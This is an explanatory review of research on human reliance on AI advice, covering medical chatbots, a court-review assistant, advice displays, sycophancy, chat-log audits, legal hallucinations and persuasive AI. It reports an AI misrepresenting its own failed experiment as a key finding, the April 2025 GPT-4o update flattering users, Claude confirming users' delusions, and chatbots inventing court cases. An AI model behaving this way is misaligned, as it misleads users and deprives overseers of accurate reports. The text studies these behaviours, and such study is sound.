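The control group also had help. Its members could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, such as that of the National Health Service. The comparison therefore shows that chatbots from 2024 were a worse way to identify a condition than the ordinary web, but not that people would have done better with no help.

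Users lost the benefit of the chatbots' knowledge in two stages. The chatbots named a relevant condition in only about 69% of their conversations with users, partly because users left out important details. In seven of the 16 sampled conversations that began with incomplete information, the user supplied more later, sometimes because the chatbot asked.

The chatbots could also respond very differently to similar descriptions. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in nearly the same words. A chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

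Roughly another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the user's final answer. The chatbots mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were relevant. Users listed 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the chatbot's suggestions. Some of this loss came from users not taking correct advice, but that advice was mixed with wrong suggestions, and users had little basis for telling them apart.

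Persuasion seems to explain very little of the shortfall. Two users did seem to trust the chatbot as they would a person, one of them because it "seemed pretty confident". A third user held back some symptoms to test its suggestions, which is a sensible way to check an adviser.

Tests without people would have missed most of this. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with an AI playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on a scenario did not predict how real people did on it. Scores on medical exam questions were no better a guide, since chatbots sometimes scored above 80% on questions about a condition that fewer than 20% of their users identified.

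Newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing details, but Bean and colleagues warn that a chatbot with higher test scores won't necessarily help its users more. The woman with asthma could get bad advice from an excellent chatbot because she forgot to mention that her inhaler wasn't working.

### Court cases that people and AI checked together

In other experiments, people working with AI have done as well as or better than either alone. One of the most practical of these experiments dealt with default judgments, which courts issue when the person being sued doesn't respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles handles as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments a year in debt cases, and its staff have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026)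 audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused.

The team built an assistant that checks each case against seven requirements, recommends an answer, and quotes the relevant passages from the case file. The team then randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant and gave them up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement.

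| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Judgment request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven | 88% | 93% | 94% |

Students working with the assistant had the highest accuracy on every requirement except one of the seven, checking that the request for judgment matched the original complaint. Their lead over the assistant alone was small and could be due to chance. The evidence that they did better than students working alone is much stronger.

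The accuracy figures need some care because, across the 204 reviews in each group, only 89 of 1,428 items were defective. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have scored about 94%. The published rates imply that students caught about 67 of the 89 defects alone and 75 with the assistant. They also wrongly rejected more than 140 valid items alone, compared with roughly 75 with the assistant. Missed defects and wrongful rejections both fell, which is stronger evidence of a real benefit than the rise in accuracy.

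The students still relied on the assistant too much at times. They caught most of its mistakes, but students without it tended to do slightly better on the items it got wrong. The gains from correct advice were much larger than these losses. The quotations probably helped, because checking a passage takes less time than finding it.

The students were new to this kind of work and had more than twice as long per case as court staff. A busy clerk might check fewer of the quotations. But the clerk starts from a lower standard, since the court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a sample, including six with serious defects.

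### Conversations that helped even when the AI was wrong

Riedl and Weidmann also analysed data from 667 people who answered exam questions, first alone and then in conversation with one of two AI models. These seem to be the same data that Kong and colleagues fitted, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and a small version of Llama 3.1 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, the researchers found that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama raised it by 16. People working with GPT-4o were more accurate than GPT-4o alone, and people working with Llama improved even though it was much less accurate than they were.

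People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, which the formula for assisted accuracy doesn't account for. In a conversation, an AI might set up a calculation correctly and then make a mistake at the end, and a person who notices the mistake can finish the problem. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew gained more from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone.

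People always answered alone before using the AI, though a further test suggested that practice did not explain the gains.

These results contrast with those of Bean and colleagues' study, even though both studies included GPT-4o. Whether a conversation with an AI helps may depend more on the question than on the model. An exam question contains everything the AI needs to solve it, and a person can check the steps of the solution. Someone with symptoms has to decide which ones to mention, and can't check a diagnosis by working through it.

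In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people working with AI teammates answered 81.7% of questions correctly. People alone answered slightly more than a third correctly, and the best AI on each team about three-quarters. People sometimes gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one, but they much more often replaced their own wrong answer with a correct one.

### Diagnostic groups whose members never spoke

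Combining human and AI judgments beats either alone most reliably when the person and the AI don't influence each other. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study that combined more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, made by medical professionals and five AI models. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians. Mixed groups were more accurate still, and adding just one model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, substantially improved accuracy.

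Combining people and models helped because they tended to make different mistakes. When the models failed, a person often knew the correct diagnosis. The advantage was greatest for open-ended questions with many possible answers. If two doctors and two models each name a disease, the correct answers will match but the wrong ones may well differ, so the correct diagnosis can win the vote even if only two of the four chose it.

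The researchers simulated these groups by combining diagnoses that doctors and models had made separately, so no doctor saw an AI's answer or could be talked out of a correct diagnosis. The study therefore shows how much people and AI know between them, but it didn't test how well they would do in conversation. It also used written cases and models that are now old.

Judgements made separately can still contain the same mistakes. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI answer without seeing each other's response, and a second person settles any disagreement. Across ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The gain came from cases in which the AI was right, because people who received its advice often refused to change their minds, while an independent second person tended to side with the AI.

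When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than giving people advice and 17 points worse than letting them decide unaided. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because people often found those cases difficult too. People who received the AI's wrong advice after forming their own view rejected it 80% of the time, so their reluctance to change their minds gave more protection against the AI's errors than an independent second opinion did. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

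## Experiments on presenting AI advice differently

A company can change how its chatbot presents advice without changing the advice. It might add a warning, show the model's confidence level, or give the sources without the conclusion. Ideally, people would then follow wrong advice less often and right advice just as often. If the rates at which they follow wrong and right advice fall by the same number of percentage points, the change has only made the chatbot less persuasive, which helps only people who are more accurate than the chatbot.

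### Evidence without a verdict

The most encouraging result comes from fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already determined the correct answers for all 1,918 sentences. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, using the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

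The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the workers 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the workers did better. The researchers therefore let the AI decide the other sentences on its own and looked for the best way to help people with these 280.

Nine groups of workers each saw a different selection of the AI's output, and a tenth group worked without it. These are three of the ten:

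| What the workers saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is estimated from the other figures. Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them badly when it was wrong. Seeing only the evidence also helped when the AI was right, but did no harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that, as Jain and colleagues point out, the quotations were often sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

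If people responded at the rates in the table, seeing the AI's verdict as well as its evidence would make them more accurate than seeing the evidence alone, as long as the AI was right more than about three-quarters of the time. A company that hid its chatbot's conclusions on every subject would therefore withhold a lot of good advice.

The benefit of showing only evidence is also uncertain. That display was the only one of the nine that clearly beat working alone, and testing nine makes a lucky result more likely. Its lead over the display with verdicts could be due to chance. When the team repeated the experiment with the same pool of workers, who had become better at the task, unaided accuracy was 74.1% and the evidence no longer helped. The harm from showing everything, including the AI's confidence, held up better, with accuracy falling to 70.0%.

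Jain and colleagues offered to double the hourly pay of workers who were right at least 80% of the time, but the AI's wrong verdicts misled people as much as before. In earlier research they cite, paying people more for accuracy had reduced overreliance.

### Two candidate answers, or a share of the work

A chatbot could also show that more than one answer is plausible. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting a deceptive chatbot. The adviser was GPT-5-mini, and the comparison again used only the questions where it was least confident, of which there were 122. One group saw the AI's two likeliest answers, with a short explanation of each. For another group, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, gave the group the ones it was unsure of, and combined all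 the answers into a final one.

| | Accuracy when the AI was right (46 questions) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| People and AI sharing the smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The only effect clearly larger than chance is the 17.4-point gain from seeing two answers when the AI was right. Xu and colleagues call the pattern overreliance because people adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. But on those questions they were, on average, not measurably less accurate than people working alone. Fewer than one in five people could answer those questions unaided, so there was little accuracy to lose.

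Despite that average, the advice did harm on some questions. The 122 questions came from a set of 191, which included 15 that most people got right alone but most got wrong after seeing two wrong suggestions. Some involved judging which cartoon caption was funniest, which people could probably do better than the AI. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

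Splitting questions up worked fairly well when the answer depended on a chain of separate facts, but it failed on all 17 questions about deception. In one, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the question into ten smaller ones about weeds, plants and keeping cats away, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The woman with asthma would have a similar problem if a chatbot's questions covered pollen and pets but not her inhaler.

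Both experiments use the AI's confidence to find the questions where people need a different kind of help. This worked well for fact-checking, where leaving the sentences the AI was unsure about to unaided people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and giving those people the evidence raised it to 91.3%. Across the wider range of tasks, leaving the questions the AI was unsure about to people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the deception questions, the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence did not show where it needed help.

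### When several AIs agree

Someone who doubts one chatbot can ask others. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people in an online experiment advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each AI was right 70% of the time and gave a short explanation with its prediction.

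With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose on two of the three tasks, from about 71% to 74% for income and from about 64% to 68% for dating. With five advisers, accuracy was not significantly higher than with one on any task.

Agreement among the advisers strongly affected uptake. These are the rates at which people with three advisers gave up their own answer for the majority's:

| Task | All three agreed and were right | All three agreed and were wrong | Two of three agreed and were right | Two of three agreed and were wrong |
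|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

People were right to give unanimous advice more weight. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, they are right about 93% of the time when they all agree, but when they split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time. In the experiment, following unanimous advice made people more accurate about reoffending and dating. It made no clear difference for income, where people had usually been right already.

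But in the table, people were about as likely to follow a wrong majority as a right one. They responded to how many advisers agreed, with little sense of when those advisers were wrong. Agreement therefore helps only to the extent that it indicates accuracy. Because chatbots share many of their mistakes, they can agree on a wrong answer and lead people to follow it.

A dissenting AI makes people more cautious, but not necessarily better at telling right advice from wrong. When one of five advisers disagreed about whether someone would reoffend, people took right advice 35% of the time, compared with 68% when all five agreed. They took wrong advice no less often. When the advisers split three to two, people became less confident and no more accurate on any task.

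These advisers were simple statistical models, and people couldn't question them. A chatbot that argues for its advice might make people conform more, or it might help them work out which adviser is mistaken.

### Stated uncertainty and warnings

Perhaps a single chatbot could give people reason to doubt its advice by indicating when its answers are uncertain. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable statements of uncertainty improved people's accuracy and their satisfaction with the AI. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that showing confidence as a percentage also helped in some studies of older kinds of AI, though people can find these numbers hard to interpret and act on.

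More recent tests have been disappointing. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw no measure of uncertainty. Others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

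None of these ways of showing uncertainty made people more accurate. They got 65.7% right with no measure of uncertainty and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. Shading the doubtful words made people agree with the chatbot more often, 73.0% of the time instead of 67.4%. Scores for each step made them less likely to check the answer by following links or searching the web. Perhaps people took a detailed account of the chatbot's doubts as a sign that somebody had already checked the answer.

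The scores may be part of the problem. The researchers used the model's own confidence estimates without selecting them for quality. Such estimates are often too high, and showing people inaccurate estimates can't help much. But better estimates may not be enough. The AI fact-checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, yet people who saw that confidence labelled as low still followed its wrong verdicts too often.

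*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 400 people answered questions from an American law school admission test and estimated quantities. Highlighting doubtful words made people less likely to follow wrong advice on the law school questions, contrary to what the medical experiment would suggest. Describing the reasoning without stating the answer had the same effect. But both changes also tended to make people less likely to follow right advice, and neither made them more accurate.

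A plain reminder to verify the advice worked better on the law school questions, where it made people more selective about which advice they followed. It didn't make them more selective when estimating quantities, and the paper warns that people may learn to ignore a message that appears every time. Showing the same reminder on every answer also doesn't help people tell which answers to doubt.

A chatbot could instead say nothing when it is likely to be wrong. That would remove some wrong advice, but it could also change how people treat the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested an AI that withheld advice on some personal finance decisions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice it did give, while others tended to accept less. All the advice was sound, so the experiment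 can't show whether either group became better at rejecting mistakes. But it suggests that withholding some advice could make the people who most need help less likely to accept the advice they do get.

### Explanations and thinking first

Explanations seem to help mainly when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This fits the success of the court assistant described earlier, which quoted the relevant passages. The woman with asthma would need medical knowledge to check an explanation of why wheezing is probably harmless, even if the explanation were easy to read.

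Explanations can also have no effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which explaining either the AI's verdict or its uncertainty changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. Self-reported reliance is weaker evidence than a measure of whether people followed the AI's advice.

Another approach, called *cognitive forcing*, makes people think before they accept the advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. According to *AI Watchdog*, such designs have reduced overreliance more consistently than explanations have in one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent, three versions failed, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

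Many of the experiments on how often people follow AI advice ask participants for their own answer first, but ordinary chatbot users rarely write down a guess before asking. If committing to an answer makes people less likely to accept wrong advice, those experiments may underestimate how often a chatbot misleads its users.

### What the better designs cost

Checking takes time. In the fact-checking experiment, every display slowed people down compared with working alone, and search results and quotations slowed them more than most other displays. The displays of uncertainty in the medical experiment took no extra time, but they did not improve accuracy either.

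Users' opinions of a design may also not reflect whether it helps them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues in which the designs that most reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. When Tsuchiya and Baba gave the AI advisers names, faces and a conversational style, people rated the dating advice as more useful but did not make better predictions.

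None of these experiments let people choose between a helpful design and a pleasant one, so they don't show which would attract more users. But a company that competes for users has a reason to avoid annoying them. It is also sometimes reasonable to prefer the quicker answer. At two in the morning, the woman with asthma may not want to read quotations or write down her own guess, and if the chatbot is right about asthma far more often than she is, a plain instruction may serve her better.

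## What records of real use show

Chat logs, user ratings and court files come from people who, unlike participants in most experiments, chose their own questions and had something to lose. Some had used the same chatbot for months. These records can also reveal harms that nobody thought to test for.

Records of real use rarely show what people would have done without AI. Suppose the woman with asthma asks a chatbot about her wheezing, reads that she can wait until morning, thanks it and goes back to bed. The log doesn't show whether waiting was right, or whether she would have waited anyway. An experiment can settle the first question with an answer key and the second with a control group, but a log has neither. Records of use are therefore good evidence that a kind of harm happens, but poor evidence about whether AI causes more of it than it prevents.

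### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

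Before launch, the GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company weighed the good results against the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later described as wrong.

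The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI acknowledged that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A user complained on the company's forum, in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

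OpenAI spotted the problem and fixed it in less than a week, which a defender of the dilemma can fairly cite. But extravagant praise is easy to recognise, even for someone who doesn't know the right answer to their question. A model that agreed a little too readily, in a sensible tone, would have given users much less to complain about, and they might have liked it just as much in the early trial.

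In its accounts, OpenAI doesn't say how many people acted on bad advice or whether the update made the model's answers less accurate, so the episode can't be used to measure harm. But it shows that the problem seen in experiments on flattering models can get past a leading company's tests and into a product used by hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if users like it.

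### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Anthropic has searched its own logs for subtler problems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations instead of people. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three risks. These were that the user would come away with a false picture of reality, that Claude would take over the user's moral judgements, and that Claude would take over their personal decisions.

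For the first risk, a conversation counted as mild if the AI failed to correct a minor factual error, moderate if it endorsed a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. The ratings describe what a conversation could lead to, because logs seldom record what the user did next. The team separately looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

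| Risk | Moderate or severe | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False picture of reality | About 0.5% | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Claude makes moral judgements for the user | About 0.5% | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Claude makes personal decisions for the user | About 0.9% | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The first column is an estimate, calculated by dividing the number of conversations the team later summarised by 1.5 million. The rates vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one moderate or severe risk, as did about 5% of those about health. For software development, which accounted for around 40% of all use, the figure was under 1%. The overall average therefore understates the risk for someone asking about her health.

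Claude misled people by agreeing with what they already believed, or by claiming to know things it couldn't, such as what somebody's partner was thinking. It seldom misled them by inventing things. In some of the worst conversations, people suspected that they were under surveillance or believed that they were prophets. Claude emphatically confirmed this, and they came back with larger claims. These cases add no harm under the formula for assisted accuracy, because a person who was wrong before the conversation is still wrong after it. But some of these people then acted on their beliefs, for instance by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages.

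Other people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wished they had trusted their own intuition. If their intuition was right, this was overreliance in the strict sense. It shows up in a log only when the person comes back to complain.

The team also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three risks. The share was also above average where the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where there were signs that Claude had distorted someone's judgements or decisions, probably because those signs often included regret. A model trained on ratings like these would learn to avoid only the harms that people recognise.

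This doesn't prove that people prefer being misled, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Training may also filter out some of the effect. When the team used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick from Claude's replies to 360 prompts designed to invite such behaviour, the share of harmful replies did not change much.

Conversations with these risks became more common in the rated sample over the year, especially from about June 2025. The increase may reflect a change in who leaves ratings or in how freely they confide in Claude. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any particular model.

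### What a low rate means at a very large scale

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of a false picture of reality. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. That is nearly 28 million a year.

The rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are affected. If everyone had one conversation a day and faced the same risk, each person would have about a 24% chance of at least one severe case in a year. If the same 1% of users had all the severe cases, each of them would have about 28 a year. The second scenario is probably closer to the truth, because the worst conversations involved people who kept asking for confirmation. But the study looked at conversations one at a time, so it can't show how concentrated the severe cases are among users.

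Rare events are also hard to count accurately. If the AI rater wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would produce a rate of 0.05% even if no severe cases existed. That is about two-thirds of the rate the team found. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of the human's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case marked severe still counts as a match. The count can also miss severe cases, because the first filter lost about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone forward, and people who come to harm often don't return to mention it. The team warns against treating its figures as precise.

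Even an exact count would leave out the conversations in which the chatbot helped. If it talked someone out of a false belief in one conversation in 1,000, it would do so 100,000 times a day. No one knows how often friends and relatives confirm each other's delusions, either, so we can't conclude from the 76,000 that chatbots are worse than people. But at this scale, a company can't dismiss a harm just because it is rare. A doctor who misled one patient in 1,300 might do so once or twice a year, while a chatbot with the same error rate would do it tens of thousands of times a day.

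### Invented citations in court

Lawyers are a useful test of the idea that people will check what an AI tells them. They have a professional duty to make sure the cases they cite exist, can usually look one up in minutes, and face penalties if they fail to check. Some still don't check, as in the 2023 New York case described earlier, where the judge imposed a $5,000 fine on two lawyers and their firm.

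That case came early in the life of ChatGPT, and similar ones have followed. In June 2025, the High Court in London ruled on a claim for about £90 million against Qatar National Bank, in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor used it without checking. The judge, Dame Victoria Sharp, found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research. The chatbot's errors misled the solicitor indirectly, because he trusted a client who had believed them.

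Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held more than 500 by late 2025. Many of them concern people who represented themselves, so the total is not a count of careless lawyers, but it still shows that the New York case was not isolated.

The count of decisions can't show how often AI invents cases, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI. If there were 500 decisions, the rate would be one in 2,000 for a million such filings, but one in 100 for 50,000. The count can also rise even if AI is improving, because more people use it or because opponents have learned to check each other's citations.

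Even if we knew how many filings were prepared with AI, we couldn't use the database to work out how often AI invents cases, because an invented case is entered only if the lawyer misses it and somebody else catches it. Suppose lawyers prepare 10,000 filings with AI, and 1,000 of the drafts contain an invented case. The lawyers catch 900 of these, and judges or opponents notice half of the remaining 100, so the database gains 50 entries. Now suppose a better model invents cases in only 500 drafts, but the lawyers have come to trust it more, so they catch 80% of these instead of 90%. Again 100 invented cases reach the court and 50 enter the database, even though the model invents cases half as often.

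The database also leaves out every lawyer who checked and every good argument that AI helped somebody find, so it can't show that lawyers would do better without AI. It does show that people sometimes fail to check even when they have a duty to check, an easy way to do it and the threat of a penalty, none of which the woman with asthma has.

### Benchmark scores and results at work

Most records of use don't include correct answers to check the AI's work against. An organisation can fill this gap by giving AI its own work and marking the results as it would an employee's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, did this in two rounds in late 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. A model's score was the share of the requirements for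 a human employee that its work met, so 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

The November round included newer models, among them Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two top-ranked models on Epoch's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, so even the best benchmark scores did not guarantee acceptable work.

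This is a small test by one organisation, and broader tests disagree about which of the leading models is best. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2. But in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues tested models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite being weak at software engineering. Which of the two looks better therefore depends on the tasks tested, so someone choosing between them can't tell from an overall score which will be more reliable for her own work.

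How a test gives credit also matters. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test in which human judges compare AI's work on real freelance projects with a professional's and give credit only if it is at least as good. Fable 5, an earlier model, succeeded on 15.8% of projects, and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. These figures are far below the 65% that the leaders scored on Epoch's tasks in October, but a model can meet most of a client's requirements and still produce something the client would reject. The best score was only 2.5% when the test first appeared, so AI is improving quickly on this measure.

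Two failures from Epoch's October round show why an average score is a poor measure of how convincing a model's mistakes are. Hong and colleagues describe a chart by Fable 5.1 that anyone could see was too cluttered to communicate its point. In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, and a reader who saw only the write-up might well have believed it.

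Epoch's staff also now partly automate basic chart-making. Epoch dropped the task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. It probably helps that staff can recognize a bad chart by looking at it.

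## Questions where argument is the only evidence

On questions of ethics, philosophy and long-range strategy, being convinced is the main sign people have that they are right. People can often spot a bad chart by looking at it, but someone who finds an argument against eating meat convincing will never get a test result that confirms or refutes it. Strategy is slightly easier to check, because people can eventually compare some predictions with events. But a society might hand its major decisions to AI only once, and discover the mistake too late to reverse it.

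Population ethics, which asks how good it is to add people to the world, shows how much can depend on an argument. According to *totalism*, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. According to *critical-level theories*, an extra life adds value only if its welfare is above a certain level. Suppose that level is five units, and compare two possible worlds:

| | A billion people with 100 units each | A trillion people with 1 unit each |
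|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| Critical-level theory | 95 billion | −4 trillion |

The larger population is ten times better than the smaller one on the first view, and far worse than an empty world on the second. Philosophers have argued about this for decades without agreeing. A chatbot that argued well enough for either view could reverse a reader's opinion about which future to aim for.

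### Why checked proofs are different

Mathematics also proceeds by argument, but mathematicians can have a computer check a proof. They write it in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof with a wrong step fails the check, however persuasive the AI that wrote it. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually much easier than following the whole proof.

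Philosophers can use this method for some of their work. For example, they have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy certain short lists of attractive conditions all at once, and a computer could check those proofs. But the proofs don't show which condition to give up. A moral argument can be valid and still rest on a false premise, and people can judge its premises only by intuition and further argument. A proof checker would therefore catch an AI's logical mistakes but miss its false premises, which may be harder to notice.

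### How persuasive AI could undercut true beliefs

In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, Ari Deller predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes. The argument that this could damage even true beliefs depends on *undercutting defeat*. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a belief is false, while an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that the grounds for the belief are poor. Suppose the thermometer in a room reads 20 degrees, and then you learn that it has been stuck at 20 all week. You have no new evidence that the room is hotter or colder, but you have lost your reason for believing that it is 20 degrees.

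Deller argues that persuasive, untruthful AI would have this effect on beliefs that people form through argument. One way to reconstruct the reasoning is:

1. Finding an argument convincing is evidence for its conclusion only if arguments for true conclusions convince people more often than arguments for false ones.
2. Super-persuasive AI can argue almost equally convincingly for true and false conclusions.
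3. If such AI is common and not reliably truthful, people will meet many convincing arguments for false conclusions.
4. Someone who knows this, and can't tell which arguments are affected, loses much of their reason to believe what arguments have convinced them of.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose a reader considers arguments for 200 claims, half of which are true:

| Who wrote the arguments | True claims she accepts | False claims she accepts | Chance that a claim she accepts is true |
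|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 75% |
| Persuasive AI | 96 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 52% |
| People and AI equally, without labels | 78 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 59% |

When readers can't tell who wrote an argument, a convincing one by a careful human author deserves only 59% confidence instead of 75%, even though the argument itself is the same. If its conclusion is true, readers have less reason to believe it than they would if they knew who the author was.

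The table assumes that the AI argues for as many false claims as true ones. If 95% of its conclusions were true, the claims it convinced her of would also be true about 95% of the time. But its arguments would add almost nothing to that figure, so she might as well accept its conclusions without reading the arguments. Her confidence would rest on the AI's record, which doesn't exist for questions with no answer key.

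Experts may have the most to lose from persuasive but unreliable AI. A specialist who finds an argument in her own field convincing usually has good reason to take it seriously, and research advances partly because specialists do. Other people often disregard a clever argument for a strange conclusion, which can be sensible if they know they are easy to fool. If specialists had to do the same, they would ignore good new ideas along with bad ones. This loss might hardly matter if the AI's knowledge had kept pace with its persuasiveness, so that it knew more than the specialists. That is more likely in mathematics than in ethics.

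Deller also expects persuasive AI to encourage motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to believe what they already want to. Someone who wants to stop giving to charity could get an excellent argument for stopping from an AI, instead of relying on a weak excuse.

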